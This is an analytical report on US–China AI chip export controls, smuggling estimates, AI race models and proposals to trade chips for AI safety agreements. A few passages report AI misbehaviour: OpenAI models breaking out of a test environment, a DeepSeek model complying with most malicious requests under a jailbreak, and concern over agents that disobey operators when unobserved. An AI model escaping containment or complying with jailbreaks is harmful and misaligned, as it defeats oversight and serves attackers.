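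Hardly any of this reached China. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, told a House committee that Nvidia had made its first deliveries but that the quantity was "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Chinese customs was still blocking licensed H200s in September (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*), and Nvidia announced in November that it had stopped shipping them. Treasury Secretary Bessent said the same week that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions, but by then the trade had nearly ceased.

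### Why Beijing turned the chips away

Beijing refused the H200 even though Huawei had no chip as good. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* puts the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip at the start of 2026, at 60 per cent of an H100. Epoch AI's forecast for 2026 implies an average of 0.59 H100-equivalents for each chip Huawei makes. The table compares Huawei's chips with Nvidia's. The Nvidia figures are derived from Nvidia's specifications.

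| Chip | Processing power (H100 = 1) | Position in China |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | about one sixth | US licences since August 2025 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1 | US case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | about 2.3 | US refuses sales |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 0.6 | Domestic product |
| Huawei Ascend 960 | about 1 | Huawei plans release in late 2027 |

The H200 would therefore have given Chinese developers, almost two years early, what Huawei hopes to offer them at the end of 2027. Beijing's reluctance makes more sense over a longer period, because a company that built its data centres around the H200 would have depended on continued supply. In 2025 Washington banned the H20 and licensed it again within four months, and it can revoke any licence without notice.

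Chinese officials also want customers for Huawei. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable" compared with Nvidia's. Such software improves when many developers use it and report bugs, but they have little reason to do so while they can buy an H200. FDD reported in December 2025 that Beijing planned to limit purchases and exclude the American chips from its subsidies. Officials who suspected backdoors in the H20 also had no reason to trust the H200 more, which gave them another reason to limit purchases.

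Chinese AI companies need the best chips they can get now, while their government is preparing for a time when the United States might sell China none. Nvidia and AMD are unlikely to have applied to sell 3.4 million chips without having customers, and those customers were willing to pay a price that included the US government's 25 per cent cut.

Washington caused some of the delay. Its security reviews were still holding up transfers in February, and Nvidia has complained that licensing took more than half a year. Beijing's refusal also hurt China less than the numbers suggest, as long as Chinese companies could rent chips through the cloud. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that of some 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025, about nine million were available for commercial rent. Washington has begun to restrict such rentals with the remote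 access rule of November 2026, so Beijing may have to reconsider its refusal.

### How large the gap is

H100-equivalents are a convenient but crude unit of computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that analysts calculate them by dividing a chip's peak operations per second, at 8-bit precision, by those of an H100. This leaves out memory, the connections between chips, and software quality. Huawei is behind Nvidia on software at least, so a million H100-equivalents from Huawei probably do less useful work than a million from Nvidia.

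Epoch AI estimates from customs records that about a tenth of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to China. This agrees with the other totals, since two million is a tenth of the 20 million sold worldwide. The agreement is only partly reassuring, because the two million includes an estimate for smuggled chips, and customs records do not show their true destination.

Estimates of Huawei's output differ by more than a factor of two. For 2026, Epoch AI estimates 880,000 H100-equivalents, while the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, averaged several forecasts to get about 390,000 H200-equivalents. The H100 and H200 have the same processing power, so the two figures can be compared directly. Both are far below Nvidia's output.

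The best source on diverted chips is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which builds its estimate from individual cases. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI also allows for undetected smuggling, which raises its median estimate to 660,000. The documented cases equal about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself, which implies a legal and domestic supply of about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Smuggled chips would then make up a fifth of China's compute at the low end of Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval and more than half at the high end.

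Other evidence also suggests large-scale smuggling. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The stock that sellers claimed to have implied that about 100,000 H100s were for sale in December 2024. Sellers can exaggerate their stock or list it twice, and CNAS calls the data patchy and likely unreliable. Trade statistics are stronger evidence. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap of roughly $3 billion, although mismatched customs categories could account for some of it.

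The gap between the models is much smaller. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single index, and found at the start of 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. The true lag may be longer, because the index covers only models that outsiders can test, and American laboratories keep some of their strongest systems to themselves. Benchmarks also miss some weaknesses. Kimi K3's results on the simulated network attack suggest that the gap is wider on long, difficult tasks than on exam-style questions.

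A rough calculation shows how a country with 10 per cent of the world's compute can lag one with 72 per cent by months. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, a country with a seventh of the leader's compute has what the leader had about two years earlier (ln 7 / ln 2.5 ≈ 2.1). But developers also keep finding ways to get the same result from less compute. If these improvements cut the compute needed to a third each year, in line with past estimates, and Chinese laboratories learn of them promptly, effective compute grows 7.5 times a year and the lag falls to about one year (ln 7 / ln 7.5 ≈ 0.97).

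A Chinese laboratory can further shorten its lag behind the leader by putting most of its chips into one large training run and accepting fewer experiments and users. It can also read the leader's papers, skip the approaches that failed, and train its own model on answers from the leader's model. These methods help little with serving hundreds of millions of customers or running thousands of AI agents at once, so a chip shortage should hurt China most in those uses.

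### Scarcity now, self-sufficiency later

Chinese developers have complained of a chip shortage. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Hashim adds that Chinese cloud providers expected the H20 ban to slow the rollout of DeepSeek's next model. FDD describes workarounds such as splitting a task across many weaker chips and running them for longer, which uses more electricity. Companies have reasons to exaggerate such difficulties, for instance to excuse a late model, but the applications for 3.4 million chips are harder to dismiss. On this evidence, the controls restrict what Chinese companies can do.

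Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) acknowledges that the controls limit Chinese companies' compute but expects them to fail in their larger aim. DeepSeek made up for missing hardware by using memory more efficiently and training on synthetic data (text written by an AI model), and Huawei released an advanced phone in 2023 despite controls on 5G technology. Chatham House concludes that developers will get around any single point of control and recommends adding others, such as checks on who uses frontier models through the cloud.

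The argument that more efficient training undermines export controls is weaker if the controls aim to keep a lead than if they aim to prevent proliferation. American laboratories can apply the same techniques to many more chips, so more efficient training does not by itself close the gap. But it does reduce the compute needed to develop a dangerous capability. If a model that can guide an attack on a power grid takes 50,000 chips to train this year and 17,000 next year, controls that leave China with two million chips can delay such a model only briefly.

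The policy analyst Mark MacCarthy defends the H200 sales in Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026). He argues that AI progress had reached a plateau, that a chip blockade makes sense only if superintelligence is close, and that controls shut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market while Chinese suppliers take their place. He cites GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu that matches American coding tools and uses only Chinese chips. AI progress sped up during 2026, which contradicts his claim of a plateau, but his warning about Chinese suppliers does not depend on that claim.

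The H200 episode is still a problem for that warning. If American sales kept China dependent on Nvidia, Beijing should have wanted domestic chips somewhat less once it could buy nearly 900,000 better ones. Instead, it blocked them and kept supporting Huawei. MacCarthy could answer that Chinese officials had already learned the risks of dependence from three years of controls, and that a licence Washington could cancel at any time would not reassure them. That is plausible, but it also means that selling chips now would do little to slow China's progress toward self-sufficiency.

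Controls on finished chips such as the H200 send Chinese customers to Huawei, while controls on lithography machines make it harder for Huawei's manufacturers to supply those customers. Epoch AI names the equipment controls as a main reason why China cannot yet produce chips at the necessary scale. It expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years. However, part of China's chip shortage is self-imposed for as long as Beijing keeps out chips that Washington has licensed.

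### The Megaspeed affair and the defence bill

In November 2026 the politics of the sales turned against Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down over an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys advanced chips and rents their computing power to Chinese firms. US officials accuse the former executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Nvidia has since rehired Huang. American investigators are looking into whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China, and Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was frustrated by the Commerce Department's slowness to restrict exports to the company.

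On 8 December the Justice Department unsealed an indictment alleging that a Chinese electronics executive conspired to divert servers with Nvidia chips to China on Megaspeed's behalf, according to Associated Press' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and no court has yet tested the charge. Huang told senators in early December that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

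The scandal gave new force to three bills that had been before Congress for months: the AI Overwatch Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to track exported chips. All three are in the negotiated text of the annual defence bill, which the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released on 8 December. As of 9 December neither chamber had passed the final text. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the House could vote within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, persuaded lawmakers to drop a similar measure, the Gain AI Act.

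The AI Overwatch Act would forbid sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, it would also give Congress 30 days to block a licence for other advanced chips. The administration could still license the H200, but subject to congressional review. The bill would also make the licence requirement for remote access part of statute, so a later president could not remove it simply by issuing a new rule.

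The MATCH Act concerns chipmaking equipment from allied countries, mainly from ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Allied governments would have 150 days to align their controls with American ones. Negotiators softened the bill so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, rather than being banned from servicing them. Chris McGuire, the former White House official who testified on export loopholes, told Reuters that the bill would still stop sales of several critical tools that China can buy today. If he is right, the act could affect China's capacity for longer than the Blackwell ban, because Chinese companies already cannot buy Blackwell chips legally.

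When senators moved in July to add the three bills to the defence bill, the Chinese embassy in Washington accused the United States of "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China agreed to the incident channel two months later, although the bills were still pending.

### China's draft controls

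China has also begun to restrict AI exports. On 16 October 2026, three weeks after Xi's state visit to Washington, two ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's export control catalogue, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban, among other things, exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve defence and critical infrastructure. The draft also covers design methods for some advanced AI chips.

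The commerce ministry describes the revision as routine and aimed at no particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Whatever the motive, Beijing was discussing AI risks with a rival while deciding which AI technology to keep from it, as it criticises Washington for doing. This suggests that Beijing does not consider talks and controls incompatible.

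China's draft controls on AI technologies could harm shared norms more than they harm talks. For example, a Chinese laboratory might need its government's permission to give a British institute the internal workings of an agent so that the institute can check whether the agent would disobey its operators. Testing a finished model from outside should remain easier, because the draft separates the transfer of technology from access to a service, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). But outside tests measure how a model responds to requests, and researchers who want to know how it would behave unobserved usually want to examine its internal workings.

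### What Washington asked for

The timing of events is only weak evidence that loosening controls leads to cooperation. Trump cleared the H200 in December 2025, and the two governments agreed to begin a new AI dialogue in May 2026 and agreed on the incident channel in September. But the US trade representative said after the May summit that the leaders had not discussed chip controls, and the trade truce gave both sides a stronger reason to cooperate. Beijing was also blocking H200s at its own border, so it was probably not cooperating in return for access to them. Xi's call in Shenzhen for closer coordination came after Nvidia had stopped shipping the chip.

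The sales also did not test whether China would accept safety commitments in exchange for chips, because the US government never asked for any and instead asked for a quarter of the proceeds. Kessler justified the policy in a Bureau of Industry and Security statement, saying it would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". China's refusal of chips at a 25 per cent premium is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond if the US offered chips in exchange for inspections.

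The H20 and H200, older chips offered under licences that Washington can revoke, were not attractive enough for Beijing to set aside its plans for Huawei. In exchange for Chinese cooperation on AI safety, an American negotiator would probably have to offer Blackwell chips or high-bandwidth memory, with some assurance that supply would continue. If the defence bill becomes law in its present form, the president will be unable to offer Blackwell chips for at least 18 months.

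## Anthropic's argument that a larger US lead makes AI safer

A law that took Blackwell chips out of any bargain would suit people who want the United States to widen its lead before seeking an agreement with China. Anthropic published the fullest statement of this position, *2028*, on 14 May 2026, while Trump was visiting China and Congress was debating chip controls. The company competes with Chinese laboratories and would profit if Washington held them back. Some steps in its argument have little evidence behind them, though the company's commercial interest does not make the argument wrong.

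### From chips to safety

Anthropic believes that Chinese laboratories have the talent, energy and data they need and are short only of compute. Chhabra (2025), who had led the American delegation in Geneva, testified to the Senate for Anthropic that China "meaningfully lags only on compute". Anthropic thinks Chinese laboratories have stayed within months of American ones by getting American chips from smugglers or using them in foreign data centres, and by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reports that Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic expects that American models could be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028 if Washington stopped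 both the access to chips and the distillation.

Anthropic argues that when Chinese models are as good as American ones, or nearly so, companies in both countries release products faster and test them less, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. In its view, a US lead of a year or two would reduce this pressure and give the American government time to write rules.

Anthropic also supports safety talks with Chinese experts, and thinks they will go best when the United States has a large advantage. According to the news site Domino Theory, Chris McGuire has a proposal for how that might work. He wants Washington to pair narrow safety talks with tighter chip controls, develop the AI rules it thinks best and then push China to adopt them. He suspects that Beijing sees American interest in talks as a chance to win concessions. Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC during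 the May summit that the two countries would probably not be having "the same discussions" if China were the one with a large lead.

Nobody can check what China would have done if it had been ahead. The United States was also ahead in 2024, when the talks lapsed after one session, so a lead is not enough to keep them going. Under McGuire's plan, China would have to do more than Bessent described. A government that is behind has an obvious reason to attend talks, where it may learn something, but much less reason to adopt rules that its rival wrote.

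### A mathematical model of an AI race

The idea that a lead makes AI safer is older than the dispute over chips. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety effort *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team values a rival's success as much as its own when *e* is 0, and considers it as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

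Suppose two teams with full enmity know each other's capabilities, and one is ahead by 0.6. The highest safety the leader can choose without risking defeat is 0.6, because the laggard then cannot win even with no precautions. This leaves a 40 per cent chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.7, the laggard could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.1, and it would prefer the resulting chance of success, almost 10 per cent, to a defeat worth nothing. For a leader ahead by only 0.1, the highest such safety is 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90 per cent.

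The same reasoning applies when enmity, *e*, is lower. To overtake a leader whose safety is *s*, a laggard that is behind by Δ has to cut its own safety to *s* − Δ, which is also the value it can expect from winning. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the laggard. The laggard gives up if *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − Δ, so the leader can set its safety as high as Δ/*e* (capped at 1) without being overtaken.

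This supports Anthropic's claim about close races, but it makes enmity as important as the lead. Suppose the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, which allows a safety of 0.6. If chip controls widened the lead to 0.4 but raised enmity to 0.8, safety would fall to 0.5. Chip controls that raise enmity improve safety only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion.

The model also leaves out much that matters for chip controls. The laggard's threat to cut corners limits how cautious the leader can be, but the laggard never overtakes the leader. Nothing the laggard builds after losing can cause a disaster, though China would presumably go on to finish its own system. Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements as a way to escape the race but do not model them. Only the leader's margin over the second-best team matters in the model, so if an American competitor is 0.05 behind, it makes no difference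 that the best Chinese team is 0.6 behind.

In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding doubts that a large American lead is safer, and he cites the model against Anthropic. The passage he quotes only weakly supports his view, because it is about adding teams to a race in which each team knows only its own capability, whereas Anthropic's claim is about the size of a lead. Competition within the leading country is a better objection to that claim.

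### Whether American developers use a lead for safety

Anthropic itself is the best example of a developer that used its lead to be cautious. In April 2026 it released Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks, only to selected partners. With the model's help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Holding the model back would have achieved less if a Chinese laboratory had been about to publish an equally capable one. But Anthropic estimated that spring that the American lead was "at least several months", so this kind of caution did not require a lead of one or two years.

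Other American developers have been ahead of China without being especially careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports that several prominent safety researchers left leading laboratories in 2024, concerned that release schedules were taking priority over safety. OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment in July 2026, when the best American models were still ahead of the best Chinese ones.

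American laboratories also compete with each other, and they would still do so in the future Anthropic prefers, where the few laboratories at the frontier are all American. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues showing that an industry divided among more developers puts more of its resources into speed. It also distinguishes competition from two other obstacles to slowing down: developers discount the future, and much of the harm from a disaster falls on others. A lead over China would reduce only the competition, and only the part that comes from Chinese companies.

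Defenders of the lead can answer that a government could slow all American laboratories at once, but will not dare to while China is close behind. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported him. According to The AI Daily Brief, critics objected that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the industry could stop itself. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes the reasoning that connects this campaign to chip controls: if AI is dangerous enough to need speed limits, the United States can accept them only if China slows down too.

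The safety benefit of a larger US lead may depend on American rules that *2028* does not propose. The paper asks Washington to tighten chip controls, act against distillation and promote exports of American AI. None of these would oblige an American developer to test a model or delay a release. Jones (2026), a policy analyst at Failure-First AI Research, classifies the request on chips as an extension of existing export rules. Critics object to treating controls as governance because a country can own most of the world's AI chips and still have no rules for what developers do with them.

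In June Amodei accepted part of this criticism. He wrote that chip controls and transparency laws keep options open but "are not enough". Alongside the essay, Anthropic called for binding audits of frontier models, according to The Decoder. A US lead could make AI safer through such audits, because a government less afraid of China might make them strict. But they would need support in Washington, where Trump is wary of regulation.

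### Whether falling behind makes a laggard reckless

Denying China chips could discourage its laboratories from racing or give them more reason to cut corners on safety. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of people played a simple race, and analyses the choices of 338 participants. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which advanced them one step, or unsafe development, which advanced them one and a half steps and earned them more. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

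Players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than players who were ahead. This supports Anthropic's view of how leaders behave and its critics' view of how laggards behave. The evidence is weak because the researchers examined this pattern only after their planned hypotheses had failed, and the effect of race position was statistically significant in only one of their two fullest analyses. The players also risked only their own winnings, while an AI disaster could hurt both countries. The opponent's last move was a stronger predictor. When one player chose the unsafe option, the odds that the other would choose it in the next round nearly doubled. If governments react like this, China's caution will depend partly on how careful American developers are.

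In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) modelled two states that can either pause the development of superintelligence or race towards it, where racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. When the two are nearly level, both tend to race, as Anthropic fears. If both consider a loss of control bad enough, both pause. In some cases between these, the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway and fears a catastrophe, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake and is less afraid. A large lead would then make the leader act safely, but the laggard's racing would still risk a catastrophe. The laggard could decide to pause if it feared a loss of control more, and its government might come to do so after seeing the evidence about accidents that safety talks are meant to exchange.

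The fear would not always help. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a disaster that would hurt both rivals equally does not affect their decisions. A government that expects to suffer no matter who builds the dangerous system gains no protection by holding back. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a greater than ten per cent risk of losing control if falling behind seemed worse.

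In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) expect Beijing's reaction to depend on how it thinks the US will use its lead. If Chinese leaders saw American AI as a threat to the Communist Party's rule, they might cut corners on safety or even go to war. Brundage and Werner therefore want Washington to keep competing while assuring Beijing that the US does not intend to use AI to undermine the Party.

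Anthropic can reply that Chinese laboratories already take fewer precautions. By its count, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. An American government institute found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for American models. If Chinese developers are careless whether or not they are behind, slowing them down at least delays the harm. But these laboratories were already trying to catch up under chip controls, so the figures cannot show how they would behave without the controls.

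### A leader that lets its rival catch up

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models rivals who watch each other and respond, which the 2013 model did not. The rivals are two firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from a complete stop to a maximum of 1. A safety threshold, the level of capability that research and institutions can handle, rises at a steady speed *g*. When the more capable firm is above the threshold, a disaster can happen that ends both firms' profits.

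Whether the firms race depends on how dangerous racing is. If *α* is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits and *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, the firms race whenever the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). Above (1 − *g*)*α*, constant racing is not an equilibrium, because at least one firm would gain by slowing down. Between these two values, the firms may race or advance together at the speed of safety. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two values are 0.5 and 1.

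In one example the hazard is 0.9, and both firms would be better off going slowly. But if the rival never slows down, the leader earns 0.3448 by racing from the start and 0.3396 by keeping to the speed of safety until the rival catches up and then racing, so it chooses to race from the start. Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If *g* rises to 0.9, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and constant racing is no longer an equilibrium at the same hazard.

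When restraint works in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader makes development safer by giving up its lead. It slows down or stops, the follower catches up, and the two then advance together. If safety research is too far behind, the leader keeps racing to preserve its lead, despite the danger. Anthropic, by contrast, wants the United States to use its lead for safety while also enlarging it.

The two models also differ on the effects of information. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are safest when none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy makes cooperation harder because a firm that can hide its progress can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose their level of safety once and never react to what they see. Governments that will compete for years are more like Fudenberg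 and Koh's firms, which is a reason to expect talks and inspections to reduce the danger.

### How long the lead would last

Rhodium Group estimates that ending H200 licences and strictly enforcing controls against smuggling and remote access would widen the US compute lead in 2027 from six times China's compute to twelve times. By 2030, the lead would depend heavily on how many chips China can make itself.

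The table shows what these gaps might mean in months, assuming as before that effective compute grows 7.5 times a year.

| US policy | Gap in 2030 if China's chip output grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser, with regulated remote access | 5 times (about 10 months) | 3 times (about 7 months) |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times (about 17 months) | 5 times (about 10 months) |

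The US gets the lead of at least 12 months that Anthropic wants only if enforcement is strict and Chinese production is slow. A 24-month lead would require a gap of about 56 times (7.5²). The calculation may overstate the US lead, because it also puts China further behind today than benchmarks do.

The US could keep its lead with a smaller gap in compute if Chinese laboratories could no longer copy American methods, so Anthropic also wants action against distillation. Fortune (2026) calls export controls "powerless" against distillation because they restrict hardware and access to certain software, while a laboratory can distil a model just by sending it questions. Anthropic answers that distillation itself requires a minimum amount of compute, so a laboratory with too few chips could not do it well.

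Brundage and Werner accept that the controls have slowed China but think it will still get very powerful AI, only later. This is consistent with Anthropic's scenario, in which China reaches the American capabilities of 2028 in 2029 or 2030. A delay can still be valuable. If a model can find thousands of security flaws, a year is long enough to repair many of them before attackers have a similar model. A delay does less to prevent loss of control, because a method for controlling an AI system will not prevent an accident in a Chinese laboratory that does not use it.

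The Council on Foreign Relations reports that Anthropic also thinks a meaningful slowdown would need agreement among several well-resourced laboratories at or near the frontier in more than one country. With a 15-month lead, the United States could slow down alone for a while, but each month of pausing would shorten the lead by a month and reduce the advantage that McGuire wants American negotiators to have. Washington would therefore do better to seek an agreement before it uses much of its lead to slow down for safety.

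### The diplomatic cost

Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, objects that Anthropic never explains how deeper engagement on safety would be possible under the policies it recommends. Domino Theory quotes him as saying that a strategy of describing Chinese progress as the product of theft and loopholes "will make technical safety dialogue harder, not easier". His concern corresponds to enmity in the 2013 model.

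Chinese reactions give him some support. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the paper closer to lobbying than research. It accused Anthropic of belittling Chinese AI to make itself look superior, using political power against competitors and seeking help with sales abroad. It also pointed out that Anthropic's models cost dozens of times as much to use as DeepSeek's. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai similarly connect Amodei's warnings about risk to Anthropic's possible stock market listing.

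Anthropic has a commercial motive, but that doesn't settle whether a US lead makes AI safer, and the newspaper did not address the merits of the proposals. The accusations of distillation caused particular resentment. According to ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*, Chinese commentators responded with "the thief crying thief", because Anthropic had trained its own models on other people's writing. Ding adds that the company paid $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had pirated half a million books.

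Official talks continued regardless. China confirmed the new AI dialogue within a week of Anthropic's paper, and on 1 June the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, conditionally welcomed cooperation with the United States on AI (Trivium China, *US-China AI safety talk comes with conditions*, 2026). In *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* (2026), MacCarthy predicted on 13 November that Washington would tighten its controls and that the dialogue would survive. He opposes the controls, so he had no reason to play down the harm they do. Three days later Washington tightened them with the remote access rule, and in Shenzhen Xi still called for closer coordination on AI.

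Triolo's warning, however, was about technical dialogue, and there is little sign of any. The two governments have not even published a definition of an AI incident. In ChinAI, Ding argues that tighter chip controls would also make it harder to use meters built into chips to verify an agreement. He accepts that the controls may be justified despite this drawback, but thinks Anthropic should have acknowledged it. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations would rather give up some of the controls in exchange for a pact with China on AI safety.

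## Missile sanctions on China and the proposal to trade chips for AI safety

Mallaby supported the chip controls in a January 2023 essay for the Washington Post. By spring 2026, after a book tour in China, he had decided that they had failed and that Washington should consider loosening them in return for an agreement on AI safety. The United States tried a similar trade in the 1990s, when it used access to American satellites as both punishment and reward to try to stop China from exporting missiles.

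### What Mallaby would trade

Mallaby made his case in *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, a podcast debate with Chris McGuire, and in an interview with The Wire China shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. He accepts that the controls slow China down, but thinks they leave it only about six months behind. In his view, a gap that short matters less than how quickly companies and armies start using new models.

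Mallaby argues that this small benefit came with a large drawback. In 2022 American officials could have treated AI mainly as a weapon in China's hands or mainly as a technology that might spread to terrorists and criminals. They chose to act against China and so, he argues, lost the partner they needed to stop the spread.

Mallaby worries most about open-weight models. When hackers used Claude and ChatGPT in an attack in Mexico, Anthropic and OpenAI cut off their access. No company can cut off someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computers. An American ban on open weights would not stop the release of Chinese models, so Mallaby wants both governments to review models before release, much as American regulators review medicines, and to keep the weights of dangerous ones private. He thinks other countries would have to follow because none of them can build advanced AI without American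 or Chinese technology. In return, they would get access to AI, as states without nuclear weapons got civilian reactors.

Mallaby calls loosening the chip controls a "sweetener" that Washington might offer if it helped close the deal. He would not give up the controls unilaterally.

Mallaby's evidence that China might agree comes from about 30 conversations over eight days, in which Chinese researchers and executives raised AI safety without prompting. The sample is small and consists largely of people who wanted to meet the author of a book on AI. His own Chinese translator warned him that the Communist Party had little interest in anything except going faster, but one chief executive told him that Chinese companies might not be able to keep publishing their weights for much longer. The Wire China's interviewer asked why a deal was then necessary. Mallaby answered that Beijing might restrict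 a dangerous model at home and still let the weights circulate abroad, where they would mostly damage Western networks.

### McGuire's objections

McGuire said in the debate that Biden officials had considered managing AI jointly with China but rejected the idea as much riskier than a large American lead. They also doubted that China would negotiate in good faith, because Chinese officials see arms control as something the United States used to weaken the Soviet Union.

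He also doubts that Washington needs to make concessions to get China's cooperation. No government wants a model that makes biological weapons easy to build to be available, so China has its own reasons to prevent that. During the Cold War, the United States quietly cooperated with Moscow on permissive action links, locks that stop a thief from arming a stolen nuclear weapon, and neither country had to help the other build more weapons. This is a good argument about dangers that threaten both countries equally, but it does not address Mallaby's point about models that China restricts at home and releases abroad.

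McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* (2026) goes further and calls any agreement with China impossible to verify. Yet it also predicts that China would probably comply with an agreement reached after the American lead had grown, for fear that superior American AI would catch it cheating. McGuire does not explain how a better model would find a hidden training run.

McGuire's objection to selling the chips themselves is harder to answer. If China broke the agreement, Washington could stop sales, but chips already sold would keep working, and he expects a cut-off would take a few years to have its full effect. By then China might have caught up and have less reason to keep its promises. If Chinese customers rented the chips instead, an American cloud company could shut them out immediately, provided it knew who they were.

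Thorbecke, a Bloomberg Opinion columnist, opposes the trade for another reason. She argues that both countries need protection from AI risks, so neither should make that protection depend on chip access. She wants China to demand more of its own industry first, and cites the consultancy Concordia's finding that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety results with any release in the past year.

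### The missile regime and the satellite trade

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a supplier group for missiles, not a treaty. The G7 countries founded it in 1987, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*. Members apply common export guidelines to a shared list of goods, called the annex. The strictest rules cover Category I, which includes complete missiles that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Category II covers less sensitive parts and technology. The regime has no power to impose penalties, but American law requires the president to sanction foreign companies that sell controlled missile goods.

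Washington could withhold satellite exports from China. According to *China*, a Congressional Research Service chronology (Kan 2003), the Reagan administration agreed in 1988 to let Chinese rockets launch American-built satellites, and a 1989 agreement allowed nine launches through 1994. After the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989, Congress suspended satellite exports to China but let presidents waive the suspension. George H. W. Bush and Clinton issued 13 waivers for 20 satellite projects, including some satellites for China's own use.

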